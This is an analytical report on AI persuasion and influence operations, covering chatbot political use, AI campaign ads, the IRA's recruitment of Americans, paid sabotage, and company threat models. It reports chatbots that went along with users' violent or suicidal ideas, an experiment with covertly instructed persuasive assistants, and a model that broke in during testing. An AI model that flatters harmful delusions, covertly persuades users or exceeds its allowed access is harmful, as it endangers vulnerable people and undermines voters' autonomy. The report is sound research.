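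Half a percent is also a share of conversations rather than people. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would average one about politics every 20 weeks. Over a long campaign, a sizeable minority of users might therefore discuss politics with a chatbot at least once, although the people most interested in politics probably account for much of the political conversation.

Elections make these conversations more common. In eight states that held primaries in May, the share of Claude conversations about politics rose by about 20 percent, or only about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 22 states that voted later. Only two of the 210 topics compared rose more in the primary states, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

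People mostly wanted information. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, more than a fifth an analysis or summary, and only 3 percent advice or a recommendation. But some voters did ask for advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from advancing in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. Suggesting a tactic for a goal the voter already had is quite different from changing the voter's politics, but the advice could still have determined whom the voter chose.

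Polling suggests that undecided voters, whom campaigns would most like to reach, are among the least likely to ask chatbots about candidates. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, in which 15 percent said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates and 58 percent said they were very unlikely to. The share who were likely to was 21 percent among voters under 35, 8 percent among those over 65, and 9 percent among those undecided between the parties in the congressional elections. The poll measured the intentions of people willing to take an online poll, so actual use may have been quite different.

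Far more people (62 percent) expected to use Google Search, which often puts an AI-written summary above its results. These summaries could reach people who would never discuss politics with a chatbot, though nobody knows what share of political searches produce one. The summaries are also short, like the remarks in the stealth experiment.

A campaign that openly invites people to talk with its chatbot has to get them to accept the invitation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a planned conversation about a political issue they cared about. The descriptions varied at random in whether people would talk to a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade them. People found AI outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom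 than human outreach, and thought worse of the organisation behind it. They judged attempts to persuade more harshly than attempts to inform in much the same way.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that these reactions may limit how many people AI persuasion can reach. But their experiment found a clear penalty for using AI on only five of six outcomes. The exception was willingness to take part, the outcome most closely related to exposure. People may disapprove of a campaign's chatbot and still be about as willing to talk to it as to a human campaigner. Participants also judged a description, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have replied to a real message.

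### What a persuaded voter costs

An outside campaign has to pay for the attention that a chatbot company already has. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs between $48 and $74, compared with $100 for video advertising. They tried three ways of finding people to talk with their chatbot, then divided the cost of a conversation by its expected effect:

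cost per persuaded voter = cost per conversation / 0.05

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms, no reward | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms, $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the AI model cost about 5 cents per conversation, so almost all the money was spent on getting people to talk to it. The 0.05 is the 5-point rise in support for the immigrant tuition policy that remained a month after the chat. A "persuaded voter" therefore changed their opinion of a policy but may not have changed their vote.

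The calculation also counts people who barely started a conversation. With the $1 reward, 102 people wrote at least one message to the chatbot, but only 73 wrote a second. Counting only those 73 raises the cost from $53 to about $73. Chen and colleagues read the transcripts and found that people from Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people from Meta.

The comparison with advertising depends even more on the assumptions. The researchers assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its survey effect in the real world, while a video advertisement would keep only 1 percent, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. They also assumed a high price for the video, $50 per thousand showings. With the experts' median guess of 14 percent, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot even if the chatbot kept its full effect. If the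 chatbot also kept only 14 percent, it would cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. A conversation probably loses less of its effect than a video because the person has to read and reply, but nobody has measured how much.

Newer models may lower the cost. If the 20-point effect in the later benchmark by Chen, Kalla and Le faded as the earlier 13-point effect did, the cost range would fall to about $31 to $48. For a national campaign, finding enough people would be a larger obstacle than cost. Prolific had around 110,000 active American users, and persuading 5 percent of them would produce 5,500 votes. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising would reach 42 million viewers, which would produce about 21,000 votes under the pessimistic 1 percent assumption.

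### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

In the November 2026 midterms, American campaigns avoided the problem of starting conversations by putting AI-made material into ordinary advertisements. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 percent of the ads.

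AI-made political advertising grew very quickly. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 such ads by May, with about $20 million in spending. Its September release, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), reported 164. By 11 October, the group had found 220 ads and $137 million in spending, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

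Some ads used AI mainly for stock footage, such as a handshake. Others made opponents appear to say things they had never said. In the Texas Senate race, an ad for the Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender. Republicans also used AI to show opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). More than 70 percent of the videos found by October carried no notice that they used AI.

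The spending total is a poor measure of how much AI persuasion voters saw. It counts everything spent on showing an ad, even if AI made only a few seconds of it. It also misses ads in which nobody detected AI, because the researchers relied on news reports, their own viewing and disclaimers, which no federal rule requires. The total is modest by the standards of American campaigns. Advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races alone in the two weeks to 11 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

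These figures cover spending and ads but not their effect on votes. Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* in late October that the electoral impact was "yet to be seen", and none of the later spending reports estimates it. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that false claims may influence voters even when they recognise an ad as AI-made, and that other voters may stop believing anything. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, considers lost trust in institutions a greater danger than changed election results. These are informed opinions that have not yet been tested in the midterms.

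There is little reason to expect AI-made ads to have much larger effects than ordinary political advertising, which usually changes few votes. Unlike the chatbots in the experiments, a video can't answer a viewer's objections or supply dozens of claims on request. The main advantages of AI-made video for a campaign are that it is cheap to make and can show things that never happened.

Because Republicans ran most of these ads, any effect of AI is hard to separate from the effects of party, candidate and money using election results alone. A campaign could measure the effect by showing an AI-made ad in some randomly chosen areas and a conventional ad with the same message in others, then comparing vote totals. The test would need a great many areas to detect a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point.

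## Influence operations and chatbots that draw individuals into action

An influence operation can cause harm without changing public opinion if it finds a few people who are willing to act. An election campaign has to change thousands of votes to matter, but a rally needs only an organiser and a small crowd, and an arson attack needs only one person.

### The Internet Research Agency's American rallies

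The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Saint Petersburg company funded by the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, ran the best-documented operation of this kind. From 2014, its employees posed as Americans on social media to stir up political conflict, and by early 2016 they were supporting Donald Trump and attacking Hillary Clinton. Special counsel Robert Mueller, who investigated the operation for the U.S. Department of Justice, identified dozens of rallies that the IRA had organised in the United States.

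An IRA employee would announce a rally from the page of an invented activist group and invite the page's followers by private message. The employee would then ask someone who replied to coordinate the event, usually with the excuse of being busy or somewhere else that day, and would refer journalists to that person. The people who came to the rally therefore met a real American who believed in the cause.

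Attendance ranged from almost nobody to hundreds of people. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Facebook found at least 130 events that IRA pages had promoted, and 62,500 users had said they would attend one. That averages about 480 per event, but the figure counts intentions rather than attendance. TribLive, a Pittsburgh news site, reported that some of the "Florida Goes Trump" gatherings drew only a handful of people after hundreds of accounts had promised to come. It found no evidence that anyone came to some of the advertised rallies, including one in Pittsburgh.

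In May 2016, the IRA used two of its Facebook pages to call opposing protests at the same time outside an Islamic centre in Houston. It told followers of "Heart of Texas" to come and stop the "Islamization" of the state, and asked followers of "United Muslims of America" to defend Islamic knowledge. It spent $200 promoting the two events. Both groups turned up and shouted at each other while local news crews filmed.

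The IRA also gave individual Americans jobs. One of its spreadsheets listed more than 100 people it had recruited through Instagram, with notes on their tasks. Its budget included payments for "activists" from March 2016. It paid one Florida woman more than $1,000 to appear at two rallies dressed as Clinton in a prison uniform. Another activist received about $700 to teach 12 self-defence classes for a fictitious black rights group. The Senate committee cites an estimate by the Russian news outlet RBC that the IRA spent about $80,000 on 100 American activists.

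Mueller found no evidence that any American had knowingly conspired or coordinated with the IRA, according to the executive summary of the U.S. Department of Justice report. That doesn't prove every recruit was fooled, and PBS's *What we learned and still don't know from Senate reports* quotes a more cautious finding that "at least some" did not know what role they were playing. Most recruits probably agreed with the cause already, so the IRA only had to deceive them about who was recruiting them, which is easier than changing their politics.

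### No measurable change in opinions or votes

Studies of the IRA's posts on Twitter found no sign that they changed people's views. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combined surveys of 1,496 American users with records of the posts that appeared in their feeds during the 2016 campaign. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to Russian accounts. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

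People with more exposure did not change their opinions on eight campaign issues any differently from people with less, and they did not see the candidates as further apart. The estimated effect on voting was a 0.18 percentage point fall in support for Trump, with a 90 percent interval from a 1.15-point fall to a 0.78-point rise.

Eady and colleagues compare this with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which they call his closest win, although Michigan was closer at 0.23 points. A stronger argument against a decisive effect is that only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter. If the same share of voters used it, a gain of 0.78 points for Trump among Twitter users, all from people switching from Clinton, would have moved a state's margin by about 0.3 points. That could have decided Michigan, but Clinton would also have needed to win states that Trump won by 0.7 points or more.

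These estimates are not from an experiment. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* notes that people who saw IRA content differed from those who did not, which makes the content's effect hard to isolate. It also cites a working paper in which users changed how often they tweeted, and in what tone, after IRA bots contacted them, but that result is also only a correlation.

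In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,239 Republican and Democratic Twitter users in October and November 2017. Interacting with Internet Research Agency (IRA) accounts had no significant effect on any of six measures, including dislike of the other party and the number of political accounts people followed. But the main analysis rests on only 44 people who first interacted with an IRA account between the two surveys. With so few people, chance alone could shift an estimate by about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, so the study could have missed a fairly large effect. Versions of the analysis with more people also found no significant effect.

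### How the rallies and the null results fit together

The two Twitter studies measured average changes in opinions and votes, not attendance at rallies, and the rallies depended on very few people. The IRA's Instagram accounts had 3.3 million followers, and its spreadsheet listed a little over 100 people recruited there, or about one for every 33,000 followers. The true rate may be higher, because the IRA could have kept other lists. Even if the IRA had recruited 1,000 of the 51 million Americans then on Twitter, a random sample of 1,500 users would have had only about a 3 percent chance of including any of them.

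The concentration of exposure made persuasion unlikely but may have helped with recruitment. A strong Republican who reads dozens of pro-Trump posts doesn't need to be persuaded to vote for Trump, but is a good person to ask to hold a sign. Such a person is already close to acting, so an invitation with a time and a place may be enough.

The rallies still don't show that the IRA increased total political activity, because some of the people who came might otherwise have gone to a genuine rally that weekend. The Houston confrontation is clearer evidence of an effect, since the two groups of strangers had no other reason to meet outside that building at noon that day.

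A small event can also reach people who never attend it. After the Florida rallies, Trump's Facebook page thanked supporters in Miami, which gave the IRA a much larger audience than the rally did. An IRA employee proudly sent a screenshot of the post to an American activist. It is unknown whether the post won Trump any votes.

### Paid arson and vandalism in Europe

Since 2024, European courts have dealt with recruits who committed far more serious acts. In October 2024, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service, MI5, accused Russian military intelligence of trying to create "mayhem" on British and European streets through arson and sabotage. He said Russia was relying more on criminals and other proxies because European governments had expelled so many of its intelligence officers. Europol, the European Union's police agency, also warned about criminal proxies in its 2025 assessment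 of organised crime.

In March 2024, a group of men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held supplies for Ukraine. The organiser, Dylan Earl, had been in contact on Telegram with people linked to Wagner, the mercenary group that Prigozhin founded. Earl and an associate, Jake Reeves, pleaded guilty to aggravated arson and to offences under Britain's National Security Act, and a jury convicted three others of aggravated arson. In October 2025, a judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison.

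In November 2025, a Lithuanian court convicted a Ukrainian teenager of setting fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius in 2024. Prosecutors traced the attack to Russian military intelligence. The teenager had expected to receive €10,000 and a used BMW for it. In October 2025, a Paris court convicted four Bulgarians over red handprints on the city's Holocaust memorial. French authorities regarded the vandalism as part of a Russian effort to inflame tensions, and one of the men testified that he took part for money.

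Persuasion makes people value the cause more, while payment gives them a reason to act even if they care nothing for it. One way to tell which motivated someone is to ask whether they would have done the same job for another client at the same price. If so, experiments on changing opinions are little help in predicting the number of such attacks. The number of people willing to commit a crime for a modest sum, and the chance that the police catch them, probably matter much more.

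Recruits also differ in how much they know. The Americans who organised rallies for the IRA thought they were taking part in ordinary politics. A person who sets fire to a warehouse knows it is a crime, but may not know which government wants it done. Revealing the real client might therefore have put off many of the IRA's volunteers, but would have less effect on someone who only wants the money.

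The known handlers in these cases were people, not AI systems. AI could help them write in other languages and keep up many conversations at once, but it would not remove the need for cash or for someone willing to take the risk. Proxies also have disadvantages for the state hiring them. McCallum noted that using proxies made Russian operations less professional, and they lack the immunity from arrest that spies posing as diplomats have.

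### Operations that used AI

Several influence operations have used AI for parts of this work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. Both spread their messages through people or organisations that appeared independent.

The Russian operators ran a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that local employees did research for the centre, apparently in good faith and without knowing who was behind it. Much of what the centre published was their own work, not AI-generated text. The wider operation tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and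 Bolivia.

Russian and Iranian influence operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI found that false stories placed in established media reached more people than campaigns built on fake social media accounts.

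The operators may also have got schools to act for them. According to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026), they impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda. If so, the schools were following what looked like official instructions, and the operators didn't have to persuade them of anything about Ukraine. But part of the evidence is the operators' own account. In a report to their superiors, whom they had good reason to impress, they claimed to have used a fake education-office email address, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

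OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. The company's six-level scale measures how far an operation spreads, so a high rating does not mean that many people changed their opinions or behaviour.

In the Iranian operation, the operators posed as seven invented journalists and offered online publications articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of them. The articles reached readers because real editors accepted them. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce batches of comments in English and Persian, but without an outlet to distribute them, these attracted few likes, views or replies.

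Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. This fits the IRA's use of invented groups and unwitting helpers ten years earlier. But OpenAI can describe only the operations it detects on its own models. A more capable operator could run an openly available model on its own computers, where no company would see the conversations.

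Paganini (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, that another Russian operation combined AI-written posts with a fake index of countries' "sovereignty". DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question. Recruitment should instead be measured by how many people took a job, organised an event or published an article because of the operation.

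### Chatbots that encouraged violence or self-harm

Sometimes a chatbot goes along with a dangerous idea the user already has, without anyone trying to recruit the user. On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told police he was there to kill the Queen. In the preceding weeks, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. When he told Sarai he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it called his plan to kill the Queen wise.

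Chail pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital. The judge accepted that Chail had become psychotic and that he was lonely, depressed and vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. But earlier in 2021, before he created Sarai, Chail had applied for military and police jobs, apparently to get close to the royal family. The messages show that the chatbot encouraged him, but the plan was his own, and nobody can know whether he would have gone to Windsor without the encouragement.

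The American cases of 2025 and 2026 are mostly civil lawsuits, and much of what the public knows about them comes from one side's allegations. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot that failed to protect him and encouraged him to "come home" to it. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. Judges assume at that stage that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the decision did not establish that the chatbot caused the death. Nor did the settlement that Character Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to in January 2026, which covered this case and several others.

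The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in its November reply, arguing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began before he used it. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and say something harmful in another. The transcripts can show what ChatGPT wrote, but they can't establish what Raine would have done without it.

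Another lawsuit concerns violence against someone other than the user. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Soelberg had a history of mental illness and had posted videos of conversations in which ChatGPT appeared to support his delusions. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to her death by strengthening Soelberg's belief that she was conspiring against him.

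These conversations differ from the persuasion experiments. The stealth chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested raised a subject its users had not chosen and made its case in a sentence or two. Chail and Soelberg brought up their own ideas and kept returning to them, so no one had to find a way to reach them. Neither chatbot's maker gained anything from the outcome. A chatbot's tendency to agree with users could therefore do harm without anyone intending to manipulate them, and a company that looked only for hidden political instructions would miss it.

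### What individual cases can prove

A well-documented case can show that something is possible and how it happened. The IRA's records, for example, establish that people in Saint Petersburg could get Americans to hold a rally without meeting them. But failed attempts seldom produce a court file or a news story, so documented cases can't be used to estimate how often the same approach fails.

Cases also differ in how well they show what would have happened without the online influence. The men who burned the Leyton warehouse had no known quarrel with its owners, and Earl's contacts had an obvious reason to want supplies for Ukraine destroyed, so it is hard to believe the men would have attacked it without being recruited. Chail had wanted to get near the royal family before he had a chatbot, so the argument that Sarai made the difference is much weaker.

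Individual suicide cases are especially hard to interpret because so many people use chatbots. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and estimated that 0.15 percent of them, or more than a million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and some of them would have discussed it with the chatbot beforehand.

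A few dozen such deaths could therefore occur whether the chatbot does harm on average, makes no difference, or saves lives. People who decide against suicide after a helpful conversation rarely appear in court records. But if ChatGPT caused 700 additional suicides a year, the total among its users would rise by only about 1 percent. National statistics would almost certainly not reveal the increase, and many families might never see the conversations.

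Companies could better estimate how often chatbots contribute to self-harm by introducing new safeguards for randomly chosen users first. Conversation records alone would not show whether the safeguards worked, since a user who stops writing may have recovered, changed apps or died. Researchers would need to link accounts to health records, with strong privacy protections. Because suicide is so rare, emergency treatment for self-harm would be a more practical outcome to measure.

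## What AI threat models assume, checked against the evidence

AI companies, scientists and international experts have published several accounts of how AI manipulation could cause serious harm. Some mainly fear that AI will change people's beliefs, while others mention elections or harmful acts, so they look for different evidence.

### What the main documents are worried about

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment of advanced AI by a large international group of experts, treats manipulation mostly as changing people's beliefs. According to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, AI-generated content measurably changes beliefs in experiments, and models with more computing power change more people's minds. But the experts found little evidence of manipulation at scale. They also found little evidence that internet users were widely sharing manipulative AI content, according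 to The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026).

Wide sharing is a good sign that a message has reached many people, but a private chatbot conversation can influence someone without being shared. The report also came out in February 2026, before the second petition experiment and the stealth experiment.

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced an explicit threshold for manipulation in September 2025, and the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) keeps it. A model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its interactions with people, and so add to expected harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and gives no figure for how large a change counts as substantial.

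Read literally, this definition requires a model to change both people's opinions and their actions. In the petition experiments, signing rose mainly among people who already supported the petition, while opinions changed mainly among those who did not. A model that got people to act on what they already believed could therefore do harm without meeting the definition.

Google DeepMind also argues against very costly measures to prevent the theft of such a model, because it expects manipulation to do harm slowly and society to be able to defend itself. This is reasonable for a campaign to change public opinion, but less so for recruitment, which can succeed as soon as one willing person agrees.

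To find out how close its models are to the threshold, the company runs experiments like the nine on policy, investment and health, which measured both beliefs and actions. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) distinguishes how often a model tries to manipulate people from how often it succeeds. Success on one subject did not predict success on another, so a model that fails to sell food supplements might still influence investors. King warns that behaviour in these controlled experiments does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. The experiments also left out terrorism, which the company tests separately.

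OpenAI used to rate its models' persuasiveness. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four levels, from low to critical. A "medium" model was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a random person. A "high" model matched a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A "critical" model could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest. Under the framework, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated high or critical after it had added safeguards.

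By these definitions, AI is now above medium in text conversations, where it has beaten world-champion debaters. It is far below critical, since even the best strategy in the petition experiments raised signing by only 23.7 percentage points, among people paid to take part. The high level is harder to judge, because a national leader can change a country partly because millions of people already listen, and tests of a text's persuasiveness don't measure that.

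Models can produce persuasive content at almost no cost, as OpenAI argued in 2023, but Chen and colleagues spent almost all their money finding people to talk with their chatbot.

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would therefore stop assessing its models before release for the ability to persuade or manipulate people.

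Under OpenAI's updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Political persuasion fits these criteria poorly even when it is dangerous. A manipulated election might be impossible to rerun, but the damage would be hard to measure in dollars. A paid arson attack does immediate harm, but far too little to count as severe. Russia's Internet Research Agency was already organising rallies in the US in 2016, so neither the method nor the harm is entirely new.

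OpenAI's stated reason was that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and regrets the change, because persuasion was one thing that the first framework covered and other companies' frameworks did not. Google DeepMind added its own threshold five months later.

OpenAI's evidence about persuasion now comes partly from catching people who misuse its products. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) concluded that the operation with the fake "sovereignty" index appeared to have reached "relatively small audiences". Audience size is a sensible measure for an operation that wants to change public opinion, but it is much less informative for one that needs a single recruit. Investigations of misuse may also miss cases where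 a chatbot influences its users without outside direction, as in the self-harm lawsuits.

The framework may soon change again. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because of its Astra model's hacking abilities and a break-in by an unreleased model during testing. Neither reason concerns persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework as the basis for classifying Astra.

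The broadest of these threat models appeared in *Science* in January 2026. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn that swarms could manipulate "beliefs and behaviors on a population-wide level". A swarm is a large group of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Schroeder and colleagues expect these agents to coordinate, infiltrate communities and make it look as if many people agree. Schroeder calls this "synthetic consensus" in UBC's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026), and considers it a danger in addition to false content.

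The main concern in idw's *The next generation of disinformation* (2026) is the health of democratic debate, more than any particular vote or attack. It proposes looking for coordination between accounts that is too close to be a coincidence, and sharing the evidence through an "AI Influence Observatory". It also calls on platforms to stop fake engagement from earning money. Such monitoring could show that a swarm of coordinated accounts exists and which communities it has entered. Researchers would also need records of votes, attendance or crimes to learn whether the swarm changed what anyone did.

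### The sceptics' case

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. People can already find far more false stories than they could read, so producing more of them has little effect unless people want more. Much of the demand comes from a small minority who look for such material. More convincing or personal messages still have to compete for attention. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay made a similar argument about elections, where mass persuasion has always been difficult, whatever technology campaigns used.

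Sceptics claim that the share of targeted people who engage (r in the first section's product) is small and that cheaper content hardly raises it. The evidence supports them quite well. Very few people who saw Chen and colleagues' advertisements went on to talk with the chatbot, and Russian posts on Twitter in 2016 mostly reached strong partisans. Even the researchers who tested AI persuasion on 77,000 people called voluntary attention a "critical bottleneck" (quoted in Velez and colleagues).

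Velez and colleagues also say that everyday chatbot use may offer few opportunities for persuasion, citing a September 2026 article by Simon, and their own experiment supports this. They conclude that an AI company would have to persuade people openly to have a meaningful effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers.

But a lack of demand for political messages is a bigger problem for some persuaders than for others. A company with a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, although the stealth experiment suggests it can use little of that attention for persuasion without being obvious. A recruiter may even benefit if only a small minority seeks out extreme material, because the recruiter then knows where to look for people who are close to acting.

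### What AI agents could change

AI could remove one limit on personal persuasion, the number of people available to do it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. Chen and colleagues paid 5 cents a conversation to run their model. At that rate, talking with 10,000 people once a week for a year would take 520,000 conversations and cost $26,000. If each conversation took 14 minutes, the median in the contests between AI and human persuaders, people would need about 121,000 hours to hold them all, a year's work for roughly 60 full-time staff.

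This calculation assumes that the 10,000 people keep replying, which AI does not make easy. Nobody has shown that a year of political conversations has a larger effect than one conversation shortly before the act. Continued contact is more clearly useful for recruitment, where a person may agree to a small task first and a larger one later, and somebody has to answer questions and keep the plan going in between. The 2026 petition experiment tested a series of small commitments, but only within a single conversation and for an act that took a minute.

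The evidence for synthetic consensus is weaker. People respond to what others do, but mainly to people they know, such as the friends whose faces appeared in Facebook's election-day message. The students in Hong Kong became less likely to march when they expected a larger crowd. An agent that posted in the same group for months might come to count as an acquaintance, which would make its opinion matter more. The warning from Schroeder and colleagues is therefore worth testing, but studies of real friends can't show whether it is right.

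The sceptics' evidence also comes largely from measures of opinion, which can miss mobilisation. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the people of greatest concern may be those who already agree but have not yet acted. They compared their results with earlier randomised experiments on petitions and found effects similar to or larger than those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. This comparison is loose because the studies differed a great deal, but campaigns already pay for canvassing.

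A determined company could also do more than the stealth experiment tested. Velez and colleagues deliberately gave their chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to be more persuasive, though such training can increase a model's effect. They also did not test a chatbot that relies on slanted sources. A chatbot could come to rely on such sources without the company's involvement, since politicians and campaigns are already trying to influence what chatbots find and repeat about them.

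### Three scenarios

These arguments are easier to compare with numbers, using the product from the first section:

extra acts = N × r × Δ × d × (1 + s)

In the first scenario, a campaign openly asks people to discuss a petition with a chatbot. In the second, a company secretly instructs its popular assistant to argue for one side of a ballot measure. In the third, an operator looks for people willing to do something risky or demanding, such as committing a crime or travelling to another city to lead a protest. The table labels the source of each number.

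| | Petition | Stealth assistant | Costly act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People targeted (N) | 1 million (assumed) | 25 million users on the other side (assumed) | 1 million (assumed) |
| Share who engage (r) | 2% (assumed) | 51% (measured) | 1% (assumed) |
| Change among them (Δ) | 19.7 pp (measured in a paid survey) | 2.0 pp, in opinions (calculated from measured effects) | 0.1 pp (assumed) |
| Share left (d) | 1 (assumed, because people sign at once) | Already included in Δ | 0.5 (assumed) |
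| Share of changed opinions that become votes | Not needed | 0.5 (assumed) | Not needed |
| Further acts by others (s) | 0 (assumed) | 0 (assumed) | 0 (assumed) |
| **Extra acts** | **3,940** | **125,000** | **5** |
| **Per 100 people targeted** | **0.39** | **0.5** | **0.0005** |

The petition result depends heavily on how many people engage. The effect is almost 20 percentage points among people who have the conversation, but only 2 of every 100 people targeted do, so the campaign gains just 0.39 signatures per 100. The resulting 3,940 signatures might still be useful to the campaign. Using the best of the eight strategies from the 2026 experiment instead of the worst would raise the total only from about 3,240 to 4,740.

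The stealth assistant produces slightly more acts per 100 people than the petition campaign, even though its effect on each person is tiny, because about half of its users encounter the argument. This estimate is very uncertain, and it rests on the 1-point change in support for basic income in the stealth experiment. Across the 95 percent interval around that change, the result could be anything from a loss of 200,000 votes for the side the assistant favors to a gain of about 460,000.

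The scenario also describes a proposal that few people have firm views on. If the effect on a presidential election were a tenth as large (another assumption), the company would change about 12,500 votes nationwide. It would be taking a risk for a small gain. One open conversation changed support for basic income by 21 points, so having such a conversation with about 5 percent of users just before the vote would have the same effect as eight weeks of covertly persuading all of them.

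The third scenario has the weakest evidence, because nobody has measured how often people agree to a costly act after an AI contacts them. The closest comparison is the IRA, which recruited about 30 people per million Instagram followers, mostly for legal tasks. A rate of five costly acts per million people is therefore conceivable, but it may be much too high for serious crimes.

### Engagement or persistence?

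The terms are multiplied together, so halving any one of them halves the result. But some terms are much more uncertain than others, or easier for a persuader to change. The next table shows how the result changes when one term at a time is varied over a range that seems plausible.

| | Petition signatures | Stealth votes | Costly acts |
|---|---|---|---|
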